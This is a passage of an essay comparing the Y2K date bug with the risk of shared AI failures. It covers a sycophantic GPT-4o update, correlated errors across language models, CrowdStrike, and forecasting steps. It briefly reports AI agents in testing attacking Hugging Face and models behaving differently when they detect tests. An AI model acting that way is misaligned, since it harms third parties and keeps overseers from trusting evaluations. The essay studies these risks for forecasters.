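PJ Media's *AI Is Going to Destroy Us All* (1 October 2026) is a recent example of the opposite use, listing the date bug among many scares that came to nothing. The columnist recalls that the worst trouble at a church party that New Year's Eve was clearing up confetti. But a quiet night in a country that had repaired its systems well is little evidence about whether the danger was real. The list also includes the hole in the ozone layer, which governments tackled by phasing out the chemicals that caused it. And because the list contains only warnings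 that supposedly failed, it can't show how often warnings fail.

Noll's *Do I Worry about AI?* (25 March 2026) lists the "Y2K crisis", between search engines and virtual reality, among innovations that were supposed to change everything, although the bug was a fault that nobody promoted as an innovation. In *AI Is Driving Many Crazy*, written by February 2026, Briggs compares alarm about AI to Y2K "infected by covid". His better argument is that society already copes when payment networks or air traffic control go down.

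Quiggin, writing as John Q (2024), called the Y2K panic "obviously false" in *The AI boom in electricity demand*, posted on 30 November 2024. The post was about forecasts of how much electricity AI would use and did not discuss AI systems failing, so readers could easily misuse it. Several programmers objected to the Y2K remark, and he replied the next day that he should probably have left it out. One of them had spent three years on a repair team at an organisation that stored years as a single digit. Its systems had significant problems on 1 January 1990, when the year went from 9 to 0. A few organisations therefore had a small precedent for the century rollover ten years before it happened.

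Bryan (2026) argues against any comparison in *10 ways the AI Apocalypse Is Not Like Y2K*, a blog post of 25 May. He writes that the date bug had a deadline and a known repair, and that a senator could understand it. He may have written the list before that date, because he says GPT-4 could pass the bar exam "two years ago" and OpenAI released that model in March 2023. Noonan's column, *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It’s Real*, dates from late November 2023, since she mentions that OpenAI had fired and rehired its chief executive the week before.

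These writers often compare the bug with different things. Dash and Mogull worried about flaws that AI finds in ordinary software, while Bryan and Noonan worried about AI systems themselves. The date bug is much more like the software flaws.

### Eight features of the date bug and one AI failure

An update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, is a good comparison because it went wrong for a very large number of people at once. The update, which OpenAI released in late April 2025, flattered users and encouraged bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.

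| Feature | Date bug | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| Shared defect | Thousands of programmers had written it separately | One model served everyone |
| Known trigger | 1 January 2000 | None |
| Known repair | Wider year fields, windows or slow clocks | Return to the previous version |
| Defect that can be located | Usually, by searching for dates | No single place to search |
| Test before the event | Set the clock forward | OpenAI had no specific test for flattery |
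| Visible failure | Dead card terminals, but not the Sheffield results | Yes, within days |
| Return to manual work | Often possible | Easy, since most people could do without the chatbot |
| Supplier's incentive to fix | Upgrade sales and fear of lawsuits | Public complaints, although trial users had liked the update |

The date bug had a known date, a one-line description and a known repair, but the flattery failure had none of these in the same sense. Any conversation could set it off. A programmer could describe the date bug precisely as 00 being read as 1900, but nobody can write a similar rule for where friendliness becomes flattery. OpenAI could go back to an old version of the model, but that would also bring back the old version's faults. Engineers could not find and change a faulty line, because a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training.

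Perhaps the most serious difference is that AI developers have no equivalent of the test that exposed date bugs. *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, an undated post written after March 2020, presents the date bug as a success for AI developers to copy, and it also points out that owners could change the date on their systems to see what would happen if they did nothing. A model's testers can check only the situations they think of. OpenAI released the update after its general tests looked good, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

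AI suppliers can also have an incentive to leave a failure unfixed, because people often like being flattered, whereas no customer wanted a payroll program to treat 2000 as 1900. The incentives to fix security flaws are mixed too. Mogull praises Anthropic for giving Mythos Preview first to a limited group of companies and volunteer programmers, so that they could repair important software before others had similar tools. Dash thinks it was luck that a fairly careful company was ahead, and expects most of its rivals to be more reckless. Many maintainers of widely shared code are unpaid, and he says poor AI-written contributions are already overwhelming them.

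Briggs's point about manual work is strongest for failures that stop a system. Staff have no reason to switch to manual work if a chatbot still runs but gives plausible wrong answers, as the Sheffield software did. A company that has let its trained staff go may also find manual work much harder than it was in 2000.

The date bug is a better guide to the flaws that AI finds in ordinary software. These flaws are in particular lines of code, and a programmer can usually write a patch. Mythos Preview found one that was 27 years old in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mogull's advice that organisations start by listing what software they run also resembles that of a 1997 repair guide. The difficult part is getting patches onto machines whose owners are slow or don't know what they have. One important difference is that no attackers were looking for date faults.

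Counts of flaws can mislead forecasters just as counts of embedded chips did. Selden (2026), in *The patch tsunami is here, and it’s not someone else’s problem*, reports that monthly disclosures of new flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,477 in July. Attackers started using about 18 flaws a month between January and August, fewer than one for every 250 disclosed. Mogull says one reason for the gap is that existing defences can prevent attackers from using a flaw. Mythos Preview found several flaws in the Linux operating system but, after several thousand scans, could not use any of them to break in remotely because of defences added over the years.

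### One provider can change the model for everyone

AI is sometimes easier to repair than old software was. When OpenAI withdrew its update, users did not have to install anything, whereas date-bug patches helped only the customers who installed them. Mogull notes that Anthropic can also monitor how people use Mythos Preview and cut off abuse, because the model runs only on large computer systems that the company controls.

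However, this control means that any update could make many systems fail at once, since a mistake reaches everyone as quickly as a repair. Using several providers helps less if their models tend to be wrong on the same cases. Providers can't withdraw open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and Mogull expects such models to eventually have some of Mythos Preview's abilities.

### Retirement dates

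Scheduled model retirements are the closest AI parallel to 1 January 2000. Many companies build products that send requests over the internet to a provider's model. When the provider retires that model, the requests start failing on a date announced in advance.

Anthropic's deprecation page listed 19 February 2026 as the retirement date for Claude Sonnet 3.7. The company told developers on 28 October 2025, nearly four months ahead. It advised them to check which models their programs used and to test replacements well before the date, much as GAO had told federal agencies to list their systems before repairing them.

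Developers had to test whether their requests still worked. Newer Claude models rejected requests that set two particular controls on randomness at once. They could also end a reply with a new code, meaning that the model had declined to answer, which an old program might not recognise. Developers also had to test whether the new model's answers were good enough for the job, which only they could judge.

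This second test is harder than a clock-forward test because two models can give different answers that both look reasonable, whereas a program that prints 1900 is plainly wrong. It is easier in another way, because a developer can send the same old cases to both models and compare the results without touching the live system. If 300 randomly chosen past cases show no harmful difference, the rule used for the Cambridge departments gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% for the rate of harmful differences. A company that handles 10,000 cases a month could still have about 100 harmful differences a month.

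A provider can postpone a model's retirement if too many customers are unprepared, but the date bug's deadline was fixed. Moving to a newer model only delays the problem, because that model will be retired too, and windowing also only delayed the date bug. A commenter on Quiggin's post described a date repair in the Swiss canton of Neuchâtel that put off the failure for 20 years. When the repair expired, by his account, a couple of thousand people lost their heating for two weeks in winter.

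Forecasters can therefore learn from model retirements how many companies know which models they depend on, but retirements are much weaker evidence about whether the models might all fail together on an ordinary day.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The best recent example of software failing in many places at once, without warning, is the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, which did not involve a faulty AI model. CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, its program for detecting attacks on computers, and about 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the machines could not restart properly, and staff often had to repair them one at a time. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment.

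This was a common-mode failure, with one defect and one trigger. Microsoft estimated that fewer than 1% of all Windows machines had crashed, but the harm was greater than that share suggests because large organisations were the main buyers of Falcon. A backup server running the same program could also crash along with the original. The cancelled flights were a cascade from that failure, since aircraft do not run Falcon.

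According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the update contained a rule that needed 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20 and crashed when it tried to read the missing one. The mismatch had existed since February, but earlier rules had accepted any value in the 21st place, so the program had never needed to read it.

| Step from the date-bug work | Could it have caught the fault? |
|---|---|
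| Counting exposure | No, but it would have shown how many important services used one product |
| Watching for early failures | No, because earlier updates had worked and gave false reassurance |
| Readiness reports | Probably not, since CrowdStrike did not know about the fault |
| Trying the trigger on a copy | Yes, if someone had installed the finished update on an ordinary Windows machine |
| Mapping dependencies | No, but it would have told airlines and hospitals where to prepare manual work |

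Only CrowdStrike could have run the decisive test. Customers could stay a version behind on the main program, but that setting did not cover this kind of update. CrowdStrike's automatic checker also had a fault and passed the update. The company later promised to release such updates in stages and give customers more control over them. If it had first sent this update to 1% of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

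The large number of flaws found by AI increases the downside of that precaution. Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" and, where possible, to turn on suppliers' automatic updates. Selden says Microsoft fixed a record 1,413 flaws in October 2026. If each fix had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of crashing the machines that received it, the chance of at least one such crash that month would be about 13%. The real risk could be higher or lower, and many fixes reach only some machines. Releasing updates slowly would limit the damage from a faulty one, but it would also give attackers more time to break into machines that haven't been updated.

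## Measuring how likely AI systems are to fail together

The 1 in 10,000 chance in that calculation was a guess, like many of the failure rates that Jones and Gartner used in the 1990s. People who forecast AI failures can replace some guesses with measurements, because the systems are already in use and anyone can ask several models the same questions. They can measure fairly well how many firms share a provider and how often two models make the same mistake. It is much harder to measure how often a shared mistake would disrupt many organisations at once.

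### How many firms rely on the same few providers

Financial regulators collect some of the best data on exposure. In October 2026, two British regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published their fourth survey of firms' use of AI, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The 2026 figures below come from a law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The 2022 figures for models come from *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. The other earlier figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024).

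| Survey | Firms using AI | Top three providers' share of model suppliers named | Top three providers' share of cloud suppliers named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 58% | 18% | Not given |
| 2024 | 75% | 44% | 73% |
| 2026 | 86% | 54% | 79% |

The rise is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that the firms surveyed and the questions changed after 2024, and that most of the detailed findings come from 105 full responses out of 196. The 2026 figure for models also covers only suppliers that provide access over the internet.

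These percentages are shares of the supplier relationships that firms reported, so they can understate the share of firms that are exposed. If each of 100 firms names one of the top three providers and one small provider, the top three have 50% of the relationships, even though all 100 firms use one of them.

In the *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, Garvey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead counted the firms using each provider's models. Among the financial firms they surveyed around the world, 76% used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's. Since 76% and 57% add up to 133%, at least 33% of the firms used both OpenAI's and Google's. Having a second model helps these firms if one provider goes offline, but it helps less if both models make the same mistakes.

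A firm that uses OpenAI's models may use them only to draft emails. In the British survey, 80% of firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), but only 2% gave agents broad autonomy. The ten largest users had 62% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly important. A forecaster would therefore learn more from knowing which models those ten firms use than from the average for all 196.

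Few regulators have even this much data. The Financial Stability Board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 replies, covering 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most of their data collection was voluntary for firms, and definitions of AI differed between countries. The few that asked how critical an AI service was mostly relied on firms' own ratings, which is the same problem people had with readiness reports in 1999. The Board found no direct measure of how firms' AI models might interact in a crisis. As a substitute, it suggested counting how many firms use each widely used model.

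Outages may provide a better test of dependence. The Board cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that trading volume and price swings in financial markets were associated with outages of ChatGPT. An outage is a small, unplanned trial of losing a provider, but it doesn't test what happens when the model keeps running and gives bad answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on the risks of AI, warns that even models from separate developers may share weaknesses.

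### Twenty-seven programs that were supposed to fail separately

Engineers tested a similar worry about ordinary software forty years ago. In "N-version programming", several teams write separate programs from the same specification, and the system runs them side by side and uses the majority answer. The method works best if the programs fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine, each working alone, wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more random tests and compared the answers with those of a program they had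 good reason to trust.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with the roughly 127 times their individual failure rates would imply if they had failed independently.

Two of the programs show how strong the dependence could be. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 tests, and program 20, from California, failed on 936, including all 323 that program 8 failed. If their failures had been independent, both programs would have failed on the same test about once in three million tests. Other pairs shared few failures or none, so nobody could have predicted this overlap from knowing that different people had written the programs.

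Roughly half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For instance, some students forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle at the middle one is 180 degrees. But programs with the same fault did not always fail on the same tests. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and this fault made more than one program fail on the same test only eight times.

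Voting could still help. No more than eight programs ever failed on the same test, so a majority vote among all 27 would have been right on all million tests. But real systems rarely have more than two or three versions, and in a system with three, two that share a fault can outvote the correct one.

The experiment used students, short programs and a single problem, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs. Supporters of N-version programming criticised it anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing the work. Whether separately written versions fail together has become a practical question again. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program. If the same model writes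 them all, the versions seem likely to share more misunderstandings than those written by the 27 students.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to two public sets of multiple-choice questions. One set had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, and the other from 349 models to 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. The average was 60% among the 71 models and 42% among the 349, compared with 33% and 13% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong answers.

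Models from the same company agreed more with each other, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. This suggests that a firm can't count on avoiding shared mistakes by buying two of the best models from rival providers.

Better models don't necessarily fail together more often. Two models that each get 5% of questions wrong can both be wrong on at most 5%, however similar their mistakes are. Two weaker models that each get 30% wrong would both be wrong on 9% even if their errors were independent. As models improve, their remaining mistakes are increasingly on hard or misleading questions, so agreement on those mistakes can rise while the number of shared mistakes falls.

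Comparing models with random choice also makes their agreement look more unusual than it is, because good wrong answers are meant to be tempting, and human students would choose some more often than others too. The 60% figure is therefore good evidence that models make similar mistakes, but weaker evidence that this is due to how companies build them.

Researchers have since measured the overlap in other ways. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one of them is wrong. This is a better measure for forecasters because it falls when one model answers correctly where the other is wrong.

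Two studies measured how strongly models' errors were correlated on tasks with numerical answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Even excellent forecasters' errors would be somewhat correlated, because an unexpected event makes everyone wrong in the same direction. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared rough numerical estimates by 15 small models and found a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 after limiting the effect of extreme answers. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others. Asking one model the same question several times removed some random variation but left the error that all its answers shared.

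If models share mistakes, taking a majority vote among them is a poor safeguard. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so on 14.1% of questions the vote was wrong even though some model had the correct answer.

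Using one AI to check another has a similar weakness. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of AI judge made correlated errors when they graded work against written criteria, and that paying for each vendor's better version did not fix this. The cause is unclear. The judges may share tendencies from training, or the human graders may have followed unwritten conventions.

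For a forecaster, the most useful of these studies is *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), because it counted how often all the models failed on the same question. In a group of 15 leading models, all 15 were wrong on 16 of 480 questions, or 3.3%, with a 95% range of 1.9% to 5.4%. A standard formula based on the average correlation between pairs of models predicted far fewer failures of the whole group, even when the group had only one model from each provider. So a forecaster who measures only pairs could badly underestimate how often all the models fail at once. Some of the 16 questions may have had wrong answer keys, which would make every model look wrong.

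### Two models that each err on one case in ten

Suppose a bank uses model A to read loan applications and model B to check A's work, and each is wrong on 10% of cases. The chance that both are wrong is

P(both wrong) = P(A wrong) × P(B wrong when A is wrong)

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, are each wrong on 10% of a bank's cases. If their errors are independent, B is wrong on 10% of the cases that A gets wrong, and both are wrong on 1% of all cases. If B is wrong on half of the cases that A gets wrong, both are wrong on 5% of all cases. The share of A's wrong cases that B also gets wrong corresponds to β in the beta-factor model, and the bank can measure it.

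The 15 leading models were all wrong on the same 3.3% of questions, so any two of them were both wrong on at least 3.3%. If two of these models, A and B, are each wrong on 10% of questions, B must be wrong on at least a third of the questions A gets wrong. The last column below uses Kim's 60% to estimate how often A and B would give the same wrong answer, an error the bank would not notice by comparing their answers.

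| B's error rate when A is wrong | Both wrong | In 10,000 cases | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, if independent | 1% | 100 | 60 |
| 33%, the minimum from the 15 models | 3.3% | 330 | About 200 |
| 50%, assumed | 5% | 500 | 300 |
| 100%, as with programs 8 and 20 | 10% | 1,000 | 600 |

The measured row combines results from different tests, neither of which involved loan applications, but it shows that assuming independence could make the estimate at least three times too low. The bank should not put the 0.77 from the forecasting study into the usual formula for correlated failures, p² + ρp(1 − p), which would give 7.9%. The 0.77 is a correlation between the sizes of forecast errors, and the formula needs the correlation between whether one system is wrong and whether the other is.

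Most of these shared errors would never look like a common-mode failure, because banks see different applications on different days. The mistakes would be spread over the year, and many would go unnoticed. The danger comes when many firms receive the same unusual kind of application at about the same time, such as one with a new type of forged payslip.

If 1,000 banks receive the forgery and each has a 10% chance of accepting it, about 100 will be fooled on average. If their errors were independent, the standard deviation would be 9 banks. The 3.3% in the table corresponds to a correlation of about 0.26 between banks, which raises the standard deviation to about 150. The number fooled would then range from almost none in some years to several hundred in others.

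### One incident and no rate

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, investigated on OpenAI's premises and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. OpenAI published its own report the same month. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to noze's summary of METR's findings, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

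The incident proves that many AI agents can go wrong together in a real system, which no one had to prove about computers in 1999. But the share of agents that joined the attack, 700 of 1,200 or 58%, is not a reliable estimate of an agent's chance of joining such an attack, because the agents exchanged messages and one agent's decision could influence the next. The 1,200 agents were only about as informative as two independent agents if the correlation between them was 0.5, and about as informative as ten if it was 0.1.

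We also don't know how many similar groups of agents had worked without trouble. One incident in 10 comparable runs would suggest a rate of 10%, though the true rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. One in 1,000 would suggest 0.1%. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, in METR's view, independent researchers would need to search OpenAI's training data to find out how often similar incidents had happened. Until someone does, forecasters should consider such a failure more plausible than they did before, but they shouldn't claim to know how often it happens.

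### A procedure for forecasting shared AI failures

The steps below are for a regulator or a large company, and they follow the order of the date-bug work.

1. **Make an inventory.** List every service that uses AI, the exact model behind it, and the models that suppliers use. Then count how many critical services depend on each model. The FCA now expects firms to know whether they rely on a single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). An inventory can't reveal that two models with different names share a weakness. It may also miss open-weight models, because staff can download them without signing a contract.

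2. **Test for shared errors.** Take several hundred real cases with known answers, give them to every model that the organisation uses or might switch to, and record how often all of them fail. Report that number as well as the average agreement between pairs. If no case out of 500 defeats them all, the zero-failure rule from the Cambridge survey puts the upper bound at about 0.6%. To bring the bound down to one in a million would take about three million cases with known answers. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, reached a similar conclusion about ordinary software, and argued that experiments could not establish independence at very low failure rates either. The bound also covers only the kinds of case in the sample. It says nothing about a forged payslip of a type that nobody has seen. Models may also behave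 differently when they can tell that they are being tested, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns.

3. **Change models in stages.** Move a small share of the work to a new version first, and wait long enough to see its mistakes. By the same rule, a harmful error that happens in one case in 1,000 will probably turn up within the first 3,000. Someone still has to notice it, which was the difficulty in Sheffield. Staging also can't reveal a weakness that the old and new versions share, because the change makes no difference to it.

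4. **Rehearse losing the model.** Switch it off for a day and run the service with a substitute or by hand. Only a minority of British financial firms had tested their plans for leaving a supplier. A rehearsal by one firm won't show whether the substitute could cope if every firm switched to it on the same morning, which is the congestion problem that utilities discovered in their 1999 drill. Nor does switching a model off test what happens when it stays on and misleads people. For that, the firm can secretly insert some wrong answers into a practice run and time how long staff take to find them.

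5. **Report incidents and near misses.** Each report should give the model and version, what set off the failure, how long it lasted, how someone noticed it, and how many similar cases the system handled without trouble. Without that last number, nobody can calculate a rate. The FCA plans to extend its existing reporting rules to significant AI failures and near misses, according to Legal 500. Firms may still fear lawsuits, as they did before the 1998 disclosure law in the United States, and no rule can make them report a failure that they haven't noticed.

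6. **Decide in advance how to revise the forecast.** First define the event, for example a fault in one model that stops a critical service at ten or more banks for at least a day. Then work out how much a quiet year or an incident should change its probability.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the sector is fragile, meaning that such an event would happen about once every two years, and that otherwise it would happen about once in 50 years. A quiet year should lower the 20% to about 13%, and a second should lower it to about 9%. If the event happens in the first year, the estimate should rise to about 83%. Writing these numbers down beforehand makes it harder to explain away an incident or to treat one quiet year as proof of safety.

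The rule needs two exceptions. When most banks move to a new model, a period without joint failures on the old one is only weak evidence about the new one, so the forecaster should move the estimate part of the way back towards 20%. The forecaster should also give a separate probability for failures that may need a trigger that has not yet occurred, as with the midnight faults in 1999. Tests won't reveal these failures if nobody has thought of the trigger, so the forecaster should admit that this probability is a judgement. Organisations can still limit the damage by keeping some critical services off the model that everyone else uses.
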